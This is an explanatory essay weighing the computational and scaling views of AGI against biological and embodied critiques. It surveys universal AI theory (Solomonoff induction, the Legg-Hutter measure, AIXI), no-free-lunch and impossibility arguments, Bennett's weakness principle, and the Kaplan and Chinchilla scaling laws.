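# Is intelligence computation over data? The case for and against the scaling view of AGI

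## The question and the terms it turns on

On the computational view, intelligence is computation over data, whatever carries it out. A brain, a chip or a roomful of clerks would be intelligent to the extent that it performed the right steps on the right information. The scaling view adds that enough computation and data, used by general learning methods, will produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as able as a typical person on most cognitive tasks. A great deal of money depends on whether the scaling view is right. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade.

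Critics of both views come mostly from biology, philosophy and robotics. Some hold that intelligence is a living thing's capacity to keep itself or its lineage going, and others hold that it depends on having a body. They add that under the computational view, every lower score is wrongly counted as a fault, even though it may not be a failure for the creature that produced it.

### Computation, data, loss and compute

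Computation is the step-by-step transformation of symbols or numbers according to rules. Long division on paper is computation, and so is everything a digital computer does. Data are recorded examples, such as text, photographs or the moves of past games. A trained model is a set of numbers fitted to data, together with a rule for turning a new input into an output.

Predicting the next word shows how these terms relate. Suppose a collection of text contains the phrase "the cat" ten times, followed six times by "sat", three times by "slept" and once by "ran". A program that counts these cases and divides by ten already has a tiny model. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, 2009) explains that the language models behind the speech recognition and machine translation of the 2000s worked largely this way, as huge tables of probabilities for short word sequences.

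Loss measures how badly a model predicts. For this task the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next, so it is close to zero when the model was nearly certain of that word and rises as the probability falls.

| Next word | Times seen | Probability | Loss if this word comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| sat | 6 | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| slept | 3 | 0.3 | 1.20 |
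| ran | 1 | 0.1 | 2.30 |

On new text with the same proportions, the average loss is 0.90. A program that gave each of the three candidate words an equal chance would average 1.10, so using the data lowered the loss by 0.20. Counting more occurrences of "the cat" will not bring the average below 0.90, because those two words do not determine the next one. To do better, the model has to use more of the preceding text, which requires far more data because any particular long sequence of words is rare.

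It also needs more compute, which is the amount of calculation spent on training or running a model, measured in arithmetic operations. Counting takes roughly one addition per word. A modern language model passes the preceding text through billions of adjustable numbers to predict the next word. Training repeatedly compares the prediction with the real next word and shifts each number slightly to lower the loss. Loss is then the model's objective, the quantity that training reduces. Methods also differ in algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute they need to reach a given level of performance. Genewein and colleagues report that the compute needed to match a landmark image-recognition system of 2012 has fallen about threefold a year.

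Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, gives one reason to think that a lower loss on text has to do with intelligence. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), he argues that predicting the next word well takes grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, so a system that masters the task acquires much else on the way. In people, however, brain damage can take away language and leave the ability to do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models show no such clean separation between language and other abilities. That may be true, but it leaves open how far the abilities they acquire extend.

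### Three claims

People who argue about scaling often conflate three claims. The description claim is that intelligence is best described as computation over data. The growth claim is that more data and computation yield more intelligence. The sufficiency claim is that increasing data and computation is enough to reach AGI.

The description claim can be true where the growth claim is false. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, describe a checkerboard with two diagonally opposite corners cut off, and ask whether 31 tiles, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover the remaining 62. A machine could try every arrangement, which would take an enormous amount of computation, and find that none works. Or it could use the fact that the missing corners have the same color, which leaves 32 squares of one color and 30 of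 the other. Every tile covers one square of each color, so the tiles can't cover the board. Both methods are computation, but the intelligent one uses very little, and running the first on a faster machine gives the answer sooner without making the machine more intelligent. Newell and Simon concede that finding the coloring argument may itself be a search, through ways of representing the puzzle instead of ways of laying tiles. A defender of the growth claim needs that concession, because using more compute to search through representations might produce insight.

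More data can also improve a system without being enough to produce general intelligence. Halevy and colleagues describe a program by James Hays and Alexei Efros that removes an unwanted object from a photograph and fills the hole with pixels from other photographs. The same algorithm did poorly with thousands of pictures and quite well with millions. It may do better still with billions, but it will still only be able to patch photographs.

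The sufficiency claim also doesn't depend on the description claim. A philosopher may expect scaled-up systems to match people on most tasks but deny that they are intelligent, because AGI is a matter of performance and the description claim is about what intelligence consists in. An experiment in which loss falls as compute rises is therefore evidence about growth, but it provides little evidence for or against the description claim. Likewise, even if a biologist showed that intelligence in animals is closely tied to staying alive, scaled-up systems might still reach AGI.

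### From symbols to data

Newell and Simon gave the computational view its classic form. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that holds symbols (physical patterns), joins them into larger expressions, and runs processes that create, change, copy and destroy those expressions. An expression designates an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on it. The system can also interpret expressions, meaning it can carry out a process that an expression designates, as a computer does when it runs a stored program. They hypothesized that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action."

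They used "necessary" to mean that anything with general intelligence, people included, will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system. They used "sufficient" to mean that any such system of sufficient size "can be organized further" to show general intelligence. This is a weaker claim than the scaling view makes, because it requires organization as well as size. They also treated the hypothesis as empirical and open to refutation. Working programs were to test sufficiency, and computer models of human problem solving were to test necessity.

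They were wary of brute force. Chess programs of the time examined up to a million branching lines of play, while grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred. Grandmasters relied on knowledge of something like 50,000 familiar patterns and the responses they suggest. For much of the 1980s, the usual answer to how a machine would get such knowledge was that people would write it down as logical statements and hand-made grammars.

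The argument moved from rules to data in large part because writing rules and labeling text by hand took so much money and work. Halevy and colleagues, all three then at Google, point to an informal grammar of English that filled more than 1,700 pages and was still incomplete. Project Halo, which encoded knowledge from a chemistry textbook so that software could reason with it, cost $10,000 a page. At that rate, a trillion web pages would cost ten thousand trillion dollars. Labeling text by hand was also slow, and experts disagreed about the labels. Translation and transcription didn't need hand-labeling because people do both every day and leave the results behind, which provides many examples of input and output. In 2006 Google released word-sequence counts from a trillion words of uncorrected web text, a million times the size of a standard corpus of the 1960s. With that much text, simple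 counting worked better than more elaborate models fitted to less text.

The three wrote only of "certain tasks" and made no claim about AGI. They reasoned that people care about only a finite number of distinctions, so for many tasks a billion or so examples come close to covering everything that matters. This is plausible for translating ordinary sentences, but it gives little reason to expect success on a problem unlike any of the examples.

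Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), then made a thesis about the whole field. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues from four episodes:

- In chess, massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build in human understanding of the game.
- In Go the same thing happened some twenty years later, with search joined to learning from self-play.
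- In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract, starting with a competition in the 1970s that DARPA, the US defense research agency, sponsored. Deep learning later went further in the same direction.
- In computer vision, neural networks displaced methods that looked for edges and other features of human choosing.

Sutton inferred a recurring pattern. Researchers build their own knowledge into a system, which is satisfying and helps in the short term. Progress later levels off, and the breakthrough comes from an opposing approach that scales up search and learning. He attributes this to the falling price of computation. Researchers who treat compute as fixed can improve a system only by adding knowledge, but in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, far more compute becomes available, and the methods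 that can use it outperform the others. He advised building in the means of discovery rather than what people have already discovered.

Chess does count against Newell and Simon, who had judged brute force an unpromising route to good play. The other episodes are less clear-cut. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, says that Go programs stayed at strong amateur level for years while hardware kept getting cheaper. They improved when researchers found new methods: random sampling of possible continuations in 2006, then its combination with deep neural networks in AlphaGo, which beat the leading professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. Modern vision networks, as Sutton acknowledges, keep some built-in structure, notably convolution, which applies the same pattern detector across the whole image. Genewein and colleagues say that giving brute-force search more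 compute fails in virtually all realistic domains, including chess, and that better-directed search has driven the gains.

So the essay is good evidence for a growth claim about methods that can use more compute. Sutton chose the four cases, and they involve tasks where success is fairly easy to score. They do not show that any current method is enough for AGI, and Genewein and colleagues say they are unsure whether one is.

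### What the rival accounts deny

Holders of the survival account reject the description claim. For them, intelligence is a living thing's capacity to keep itself or its lineage going, and computation is at most one of the means. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) cites the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who tied rationality to the regulation of the body's internal state, and the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who held that living, as a process of self-maintenance, is already a process of cognition. If this account is right, a program with a very low loss and nothing at stake lacks intelligence, and more data will not supply it. Nor is an animal that ignores useful information necessarily doing badly, since it may be saving energy that it needs more. Ma and Narayanan object that survival is just a difficult, long-running goal,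 and that a sufficiently complex goal in a digital environment could also require intelligence.

The embodied account holds that intelligence requires a body and that processing symbols is not enough. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary can go from entry to entry forever without learning what any word refers to. The dictionary does not provide grounding, a link between a system's internal states and the things in the world they represent. On this account, grounding comes from sensing and acting. The roboticist Rodney Brooks is a leading proponent, and his *A Better Lesson* (2019) replied to Sutton within a week. Ma and Narayanan accept the need for grounding but reject the need for a body. They argue that a software agent could gain grounding by acting on the internet and getting consistent feedback. Their argument depends heavily on defining intelligence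 as motivation, prediction, a grasp of causes and learning from experience, with no mention of physical skill. If they are right, the embodied objection counts against scaling on text alone but not against scaling on interaction.

### Which AGI?

The sufficiency claim is about reaching AGI, but researchers disagree on what counts as AGI. The typical-person standard is close to that of Genewein and colleagues, who mean median human level on most cognitive tasks. They draw on the Legg-Hutter measure, a formal score for performance averaged over all computable tasks, on which human ability is one region of a continuum. OpenAI's Charter refers instead to "economically valuable work." *Pathways to AGI* (2026) argues that the framing affects what observers measure and which problems a company can put off.

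*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching a well-educated adult across ten abilities, each worth 10% and measured with tests adapted from human psychometrics. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% in total and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Mathematics rose from 4% to the full 10%, while long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things, stayed at zero. Both scores are now out of date, but the pattern matters for sufficiency because, under this definition, progress in mathematics cannot make up for missing memory. A definition based on paid work might allow that. The tests also leave out motor skills and touch, so they miss much of what embodied critics consider essential.

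Some definitions of AGI nearly settle the question in advance. Peter Norvig, who co-wrote the Google data paper, argued with Agüera y Arcas in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. By that standard, the sufficiency claim came true years ago. Joscha Bach, another AGI researcher whom Musser interviewed, thinks a truly intelligent system should not need to train on the entire internet, and should learn better than people do from far less text. By his standard, a machine that became capable through sheer quantity of data would fail because of how it learned.

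When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there," and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. No test is generally accepted. The typical-person standard at least lets evidence count for or against the sufficiency claim, because it doesn't count the chatbots of 2023 as AGI merely for being versatile or disqualify a system for being trained on too much text. It does favor the computational view in one respect, since it counts cognitive tasks and leaves out the body.

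## Formal theories of intelligence as prediction

Whether a system counts as AGI depends heavily on which tasks people choose to test. Theorists of universal AI avoid this choice by including every task that a computer program can define and giving simpler tasks more weight. Their theory is the most exact version of the description claim. It treats intelligence as two computations over data: predicting what will come next, and choosing the actions with the best predicted results. Ray Solomonoff developed the theory of prediction in the 1960s. Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg, who both later worked at Google DeepMind, extended it to action in the 2000s.

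### Prediction and compression

A good predictor is also a good compressor. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved that the most efficient code gives shorter code words to more likely items. *The Minimum Description Length Principle* (2016) gives the example of Morse code, where the most common letter in English, "e", is a single dot. The ideal length of a code word, in bits (binary digits), is the negative base-2 logarithm of the item's probability, which is the same quantity as loss in different units. To record which word came after "the cat", the program that counted past cases needs about 1.30 bits on average, and the one that gave the three words equal chances needs 1.58. A model with a lower loss on a text can therefore store that text in less space, not counting the space the model itself takes up.

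Some data compress much further than others. A very short program can print a string of a trillion zeros, but for most irregular strings, no program that prints the string is much shorter than the string itself. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. That length depends on the programming language or, in the theory's terms, the reference machine, an idealized computer that runs the programs.

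### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff induction uses program length to choose between explanations that fit the data equally well. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the example of the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people continue it with 10, because the kth number seems to be 2k. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, and its next number is 58. People prefer 10 because its rule is simpler, a preference that philosophers call Occam's razor.

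Solomonoff expressed Occam's razor as a calculation. It starts with every program that could be generating the data and gives a program of length L a weight of 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves the weight. When a new item arrives, the procedure drops the programs that predicted it wrongly. The probability of each possible next item is then the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs predicting it. If the shortest program for the long formula needs 20 more bits than the shortest program for doubling, doubling starts with about a million times the weight, so the procedure strongly favors 10. If the next number turns out to be 58, the procedure drops doubling and keeps the formula.

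This procedure makes a limited number of mistakes on any sequence of 0s and 1s that a program can generate. Each wrong vote eliminates programs holding at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1, and the correct program always keeps its weight of 2^(−K). After K mistakes, the remaining weight is at most 2^(−K), so the correct program must hold all of it. The procedure therefore makes at most 100 mistakes on a sequence whose shortest program is 100 bits long, even if the sequence goes on forever.

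The choice of programming language makes little difference to this result, as Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. A translator of fixed length can run programs from one language in another, so switching languages changes K, and therefore the limit on mistakes, by at most a constant.

### The Legg-Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter define intelligence, informally, as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is whatever responds to it. At each turn, the environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent sends back an action. In one of their examples, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses the number of heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right. Guessing one head is the best policy with fair coins. If the coins are heavily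 biased, a good agent will notice after some rounds and change its guess. Rewards can define other goals in the same way, such as winning at chess or solving a puzzle.

The measure adds up an agent's results across all computable environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, which is capped at 1, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. The weights have to be unequal because infinitely many environments can't each have the same positive share of a finite total.

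Breadth counts for far more than skill at one difficult task. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov, gets a very low score because it can only play chess, which has little weight because it is complex. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards scores higher, since it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment.

The measure also separates intelligence from success on a particular occasion. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. The player gets the note for every "yes" and nothing for a "no". By the thirteenth round any intelligent player will be saying "yes", but this time the questioner responds to "yes" by shooting the player. A player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say "no" and live. Legg and Hutter still call "yes" the more intelligent answer, because it was the best choice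 given what the player knew. The objection that the computational view treats every bad result as a fault therefore doesn't apply to this version of the view. But a lower average across all environments does count as less intelligence, whatever the agent's own needs. Legg and Hutter reject survival as the measure of success because, by that standard, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth.

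### AIXI and why no computer can run it

AIXI is Hutter's name for the agent with the highest possible score. It starts with every computable environment, weighted by simplicity, and revises the weights as observations come in. Before each action, it works through all the possible futures and picks the action with the highest expected total reward, so it will accept a loss now for a larger gain later. In Legg and Hutter's example of a playground slide, resting at the bottom earns a small reward every turn, while climbing earns nothing on that turn but leads to a much larger reward on the way down. AIXI also explores, but only when the information is likely to gain it more reward than it loses by exploring.

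Hutter proved that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI, averaged over all computable environments with the weights AIXI uses. As Genewein and colleagues note, this doesn't make AIXI the best agent in each environment, since a specialist can beat it at a particular task. AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but it may never learn what other actions would have led to.

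AIXI cannot run on any computer because K is not computable. A search can keep finding shorter programs that produce some data, but in general it can't show that the latest one is the shortest, because that would require ruling out every shorter program. Some of those never finish, and no general method can tell which ones. Even if the values of K were known, working through all possible futures would take an impossible amount of computation. The measure has the same difficulty. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, say that it is computable only asymptotically, meaning that estimates approach the true value as computation continues without limit. That makes it hard to turn into a practical test.

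Genewein and colleagues say that some approximations of AIXI are guaranteed to improve with more compute. This is a formal version of the growth claim, but the brute-force approximations need rapidly growing amounts of compute for each equal step in intelligence. To learn how much real systems gain from extra compute, researchers have to run experiments and fit scaling laws to the results.

Genewein and colleagues also connect the theory to language models. They describe training a large model to minimize its loss on a vast range of text as a limited form of universal compression. Other theoretical work suggests that an agent like AIXI could rely mostly on its predictor, so adding search and planning to a large enough predictor might produce a general agent. This gives the sufficiency claim some support, but it doesn't establish that today's training methods will find the right programs.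 Genewein and colleagues call the argument neither complete nor conclusive, and they list continual learning and robust planning among the weaknesses of current models.

Predicting a world is also different from acting in it. In *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, Thomas (2025) argues that progress toward AGI depends more on better theory than on data or scale, drawing on a standard result about causes. Two quantities may rise and fall together because one causes the other or because something else causes both. Records of them can look the same in either case, but forcing one to change will have different effects. For example, a falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down won't bring rain. In general, no amount of passive observation can settle such questions, even if it supports good predictions. AIXI is less exposed to this problem because it can act and observe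 the results. A model trained only on text can't, although it can read about experiments that people have done. Thomas's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that compressing records is enough, but it leaves open what a system could learn by compressing the results of its own actions.

### How the reference machine changes the ranking

The choice of programming language matters much more for ranking agents than for predicting a sequence. Suppose there were only three environments, with K of 2, 3 and 5. Agent A gets the full reward in the first two and nothing in the third. Agent B gets 90% of the reward in the first two and the full reward in the third. Agent A scores slightly higher overall. A different language might give the same environments a K of 5, 3 and 2, and Agent B would then score higher.

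| Environment | A's reward | B's reward | K and weight, original machine | K and weight, new machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 2, 0.250 | 5, 0.031 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 3, 0.125 | 3, 0.125 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 5, 0.031 | 2, 0.250 |
| **A's score** | | | **0.375** | **0.156** |
| **B's score** | | | **0.369** | **0.391** |

A leads narrowly on the original machine, but B scores more than twice as much as A on the new one, even though the agents and environments are the same. The new machine might have a built-in command for the third environment, much as some programming languages have a one-word command for sorting a list. K has changed by only three bits, but that multiplies or divides a weight by eight. In sequence prediction, a three-bit difference causes at most about three extra mistakes before the data outweigh it. But the Legg-Hutter measure builds the weights into the final score,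 so later data can't correct them.

Leike and Hutter show that the choice of reference machine can also ruin AIXI's behavior. They construct a machine that puts nearly all the weight on one world. This world looks like the ordinary mixture of possible worlds as long as the agent follows some fixed policy, but if the agent ever departs from the policy, all its rewards are zero from then on. With 99% of the weight on that world, departing has an expected reward below 0.01, so AIXI keeps to the policy as long as the policy's expected reward is higher than that. It therefore never learns that the punishment isn't real. If the policy predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly and gets the others wrong, AIXI will be right a third of the time, which is worse than guessing at random.

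It follows that some versions of AIXI score close to the minimum on another machine's measure. Conversely, any computable policy, even one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum on some machine's measure. Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere. Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal, since for any policy there is an environment that rewards it and penalizes the others. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which depends on the choice of machine.

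One response is to look for a natural reference machine rather than a contrived one. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to rank machines by how briefly they can simulate one another, but found that the calculation does not converge. Another response is to make the agent explore more. Enough exploration frees it from bad starting weights, but requires it to take actions that it has good reason to think are very harmful or dangerous. Genewein and colleagues suggest the more practical remedy of training an approximate predictor on as much data from interesting sources as possible. The data then largely replace the reference machine. This is sensible engineering, but it gives up the attempt to avoid choosing tasks, because the people who collect the data choose which environments matter.

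*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses tying intelligence to good decisions across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for weighting those environments.

### No free lunch

The no free lunch theorems seem to rule out any general learning method. If all possible problems are equally likely, every method does equally well on average. For example, if the eight possible sequences of three binary digits are equally likely, then after 0, 0, the next digit is 0 in one sequence and 1 in another, so any rule for guessing it will be right half the time. Longer sequences don't help, because the next digit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever digits came before it.

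Universal AI avoids this result by giving simple worlds more weight instead of treating all problems as equally likely, so a method that looks for simple patterns has an advantage. Data compression is strong evidence that this suits our world. Compression software routinely shrinks a file of English text to less than half its size, but it would be almost useless if real data were drawn at random from all possible strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits, whatever the method, because there are too few short programs.

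Practical learning systems also rely on narrower assumptions, called inductive biases. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, gives the example of convolutional networks, whose built-in structure seems to make them especially easy to train on natural images. Under the no free lunch theorems, a good model can still exist for any particular computable problem, and the right bias can make it possible to find. Guerzhoy adds, following David Hume, that whether learning from past cases works at all is a contingent fact about the universe.

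The theorems therefore don't refute the growth claim, but they limit how far mathematics alone can support it. More data will help only if the world has patterns that the learner's bias can pick up. Whether mathematics can justify a bias toward simplicity is also disputed. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* responds to the philosopher Daniel Herrmann, who argued that a well-known family of learning results supports Occam's razor only with an unstated assumption. Herrmann made the point with an "Anti-Occam" algorithm that considers only the most complex hypotheses.

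### Proofs that AGI is out of reach

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), a group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists, attack the sufficiency claim more directly. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, they say they have proved that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is intractable. A problem is intractable if the computation it needs grows so fast with its size that no realistic computer could solve large cases. They conclude that any AI systems built in the near future are "at best decoys."

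In the proof, an engineer can draw as many examples as needed of situations and the human behavior that follows, and must find a program of limited size that picks a suitable behavior for a new situation somewhat more often than chance. A fast method for doing this could also solve a different problem. In that problem, someone supplies examples of inputs with yes-or-no answers and guarantees that either a small program predicts every answer or no small program does noticeably better than guessing, and the task is to tell which is true. The fast method would find a useful program only in the first case, so running it would reveal the answer. But computer scientists already know that this second problem is intractable, so the fast method can't exist.

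Guerzhoy found a gap in the argument. The engineer needs a method that works on examples of human behavior, but the proof uses one that works on examples from any source a computer can sample efficiently, which is a much harder requirement. No learner can learn some of those sources, such as one that scrambles its answers with a cryptographic function. Human behavior is far more regular. For instance, people playing chess nearly always make legal moves.

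To show that the argument must be flawed, Guerzhoy replaces human behavior in the proof with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, yet neural networks have done it since 2012. The proof would apply equally to telling images of above-average brightness from darker ones, which is trivial. The theorem shows that no method can learn everything, which was already well known.

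Repairing the proof would require a precise mathematical description of human behavior and an argument that no inductive bias makes that behavior learnable. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that it is learnable, and says that we may never find the biases that AGI would need. But the proof as it stands doesn't refute the sufficiency claim. Even a repaired proof would refute it only in part, since a system could match people on most tasks without reproducing the way they behave.

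Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue on different grounds that AGI is mathematically impossible. They claim that people, and the processes that exhibit intelligence, are complex systems whose behavior no model we can produce will capture. They have in mind environments that are open-ended and non-ergodic, where "non-ergodic" means roughly that past averages needn't hold in the future. Universal AI doesn't assume that averages hold, and AIXI's environments include ones that keep changing. But universal AI does assume that a computer could in principle simulate any physical process. Genewein and colleagues describe this assumption as widely accepted but disputed, and mention the physicist Roger Penrose, who has proposed that consciousness may involve physics that no computer can reproduce.

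If Penrose is right, AIXI's guarantees don't cover our world. But that alone would not let Landgrebe and Smith rule out AGI. A model that could not predict what a particular person will do next might still write programs or diagnose illnesses as well as that person. People cope with open-ended environments without an accurate model of them.

### An agent outside its own world

Because AIXI is uncomputable and considers only computable worlds, none of those worlds can contain it. It therefore cannot represent itself as part of its surroundings or represent another agent of the same kind.

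AIXI therefore has no ordinary model of its own destruction. The mathematics allows for an environment that stops sending observations, and Leike and Hutter mention that this could be read as the agent's death, though they call it primarily a technical trick. AIXI can thus represent a world in which the rewards end when a certain box is smashed, but not one in which they end because the box contains the computer running AIXI. Experience can't correct this omission, since an agent gets no observations after its own end. In organisms that can die, staying intact is much more closely connected to being able to act at all.

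This is a serious flaw in AIXI as an account of a mind in the world, but less serious for the scaling view, because real AI systems are computable and a world model could therefore include the machine that runs it. Genewein and colleagues also report that Meulemans and others extended the theory in 2025 to agents that are part of their environment and can reason about other agents like themselves.

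*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) treats an agent as part of its world. Its example is the Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next color depends on its eight neighbors. Patterns in the grid can carry out any computation, so an agent could be a finite patch of cells. The world is then larger than the agent, no matter how large the agent grows. The paper defines an objective for this setting called interactivity. An agent does well on it when its behavior grows more complex but it can still learn to predict that behavior, and an agent that stops learning falls short.

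They also tested neural networks on a task built around this objective. Ordinary deep networks struggled to keep adapting, while simpler linear networks, whose layers only multiply by weights and add, did better as they grew larger. More capacity therefore helped only in networks that could keep learning. Because the task was synthetic, the result doesn't show how a frontier model would do, but it suggests that a model whose training has ended lacks something that a larger training run would not supply.

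### Weak rules and short rules

Michael Timothy Bennett, a researcher at the Australian National University, disputes the link between compression and intelligence. *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (Bennett, 2023) defines a rule as a set of conditions. A rule's length is the number of conditions, and its weakness is the number of possible cases that satisfy them. In one of Bennett's examples, which has six possible cases, a rule with one condition allows two cases and a rule with two conditions allows four. Both rules fit what the learner has seen. Bennett prefers the weaker rule to the shorter one that compression favors, on the principle that "explanations should be no more specific than necessary."

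A short statement can be very specific. Bennett's example is "All things are blue crabs," which is simple but rules out almost everything. The proof that weakness is better works by counting tasks. If all tasks are equally likely, a rule that allows more cases outside the examples will be correct for more of the tasks the learner might face. So the weakest rule that fits the examples is the most likely to generalize.

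Bennett tested this on binary addition and multiplication. Each problem was a string of eight bits, four for the input and four for the answer, which gives 16 strings for each operation. A program derived the weakest rule and the shortest rule that fitted some of the 16 strings. It then used each rule to fill in a missing bit in all 16. A rule counted as generalizing if it reproduced the full set without error.

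| Operation | Examples seen | Weakest rule generalized | Shortest rule generalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | 11% | 10% |
| Addition | 10 | 27% | 13% |
| Addition | 14 | 68% | 24% |
| Multiplication | 6 | 5% | 1% |
| Multiplication | 10 | 16% | 8% |
| Multiplication | 14 | 46% | 21% |

Bennett sums this up as 1.1 to 5 times the success rate. The factor of five comes from comparing 5% with 1%, where the margins of error are about 2.6 and 1.1 percentage points, so the true ratio could be quite different. The results with 14 examples are more convincing, but these are still tiny problems with two operations. Bennett left how to maximize weakness in neural networks to future research.

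The proof also depends on treating all tasks as equally likely, an assumption that believers in Occam's razor reject. Bennett acknowledges that another method may do better on selected tasks. Weakness depends on the vocabulary in which the learner states its rules, much as K depends on the reference machine. Bennett holds that hardware or a living body supplies that vocabulary, so he thinks it is a mistake to attribute intelligence to software alone. Changing the machine that runs a program, or the world it acts on, can turn the program's success into failure.

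If short rules have no special merit, something else must explain why they so often work. Bennett (2024), in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, argues that a system with a limited vocabulary does well to give its most widely useful rules the shortest forms. Evolution or an engineer will therefore tend to produce systems in which simple rules generalize. Morse code, similarly, uses a single dot for "e" because "e" is common, and giving the dot to "q" would not make "q" more common. If Bennett is right, compression is a useful sign of intelligence in well-designed systems but is not what makes them intelligent.

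*What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) accepts that enough compute and data will eventually find what other methods find, but objects that "eventually is doing all the work in that sentence." Like Joscha Bach, Bennett judges a system's intelligence by how little it needs to learn, counting energy as well as examples. By this measure, a system that reached AGI through scale alone could still be less intelligent than a person.

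## Training experiments: how results change with compute and data

Experiments can partly answer how much compute and data "eventually" requires. Researchers train models of different sizes on different amounts of data, fit a curve to the results, and train a larger model to see whether its results fit the curve. They call this curve a scaling law. A reliable scaling law lets a company estimate what a training run will achieve before paying for it.

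### The first scaling laws for language models

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, were the first to find such a curve for language models over a very wide range of sizes. They trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind modern chatbots, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The models ranged from 768 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to 1.5 billion, and the training text ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They measured the loss on text that was not used in training.

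The loss followed a power law, meaning that each doubling of a quantity multiplied the loss by the same factor. With plenty of data, doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95, so a model a thousand times larger had a loss about 40% lower. The gains shrank when Kaplan and colleagues enlarged the model without adding data, or added data without enlarging the model. Changing the ratio of the network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 only slightly affected the loss.

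Larger models also needed fewer examples to reach the same loss. Scale therefore improved the models even by Bennett and Bach's standard of learning from little data, although the larger models used more computation on each example.

### Dividing compute between size and data

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a laboratory with ten times the compute should make its model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much data. Laboratories put most of their extra compute into larger models. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

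Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that these models were much too large for the amount of text they were trained on. They traced their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues partly to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step shifts the parameters. Developers usually lower it during a run so that the model can settle. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model and took some of their losses from partway through, when the rate was still high. A model measured at that point does worse than one whose schedule was designed to end there, and this distorted their estimate of the effect of data.

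Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In one set of runs, they fixed the compute at each of nine levels and varied the model size, so smaller models were trained on more text. The loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because the smallest models had too little capacity and the largest were trained on too little text. They also estimated the best split between model size and data in two other ways. All three methods indicated that size and data should grow at about the same rate, so ten times more compute calls for roughly three times more of each.

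One of the methods was to fit a formula to all the final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from limited model size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training data. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

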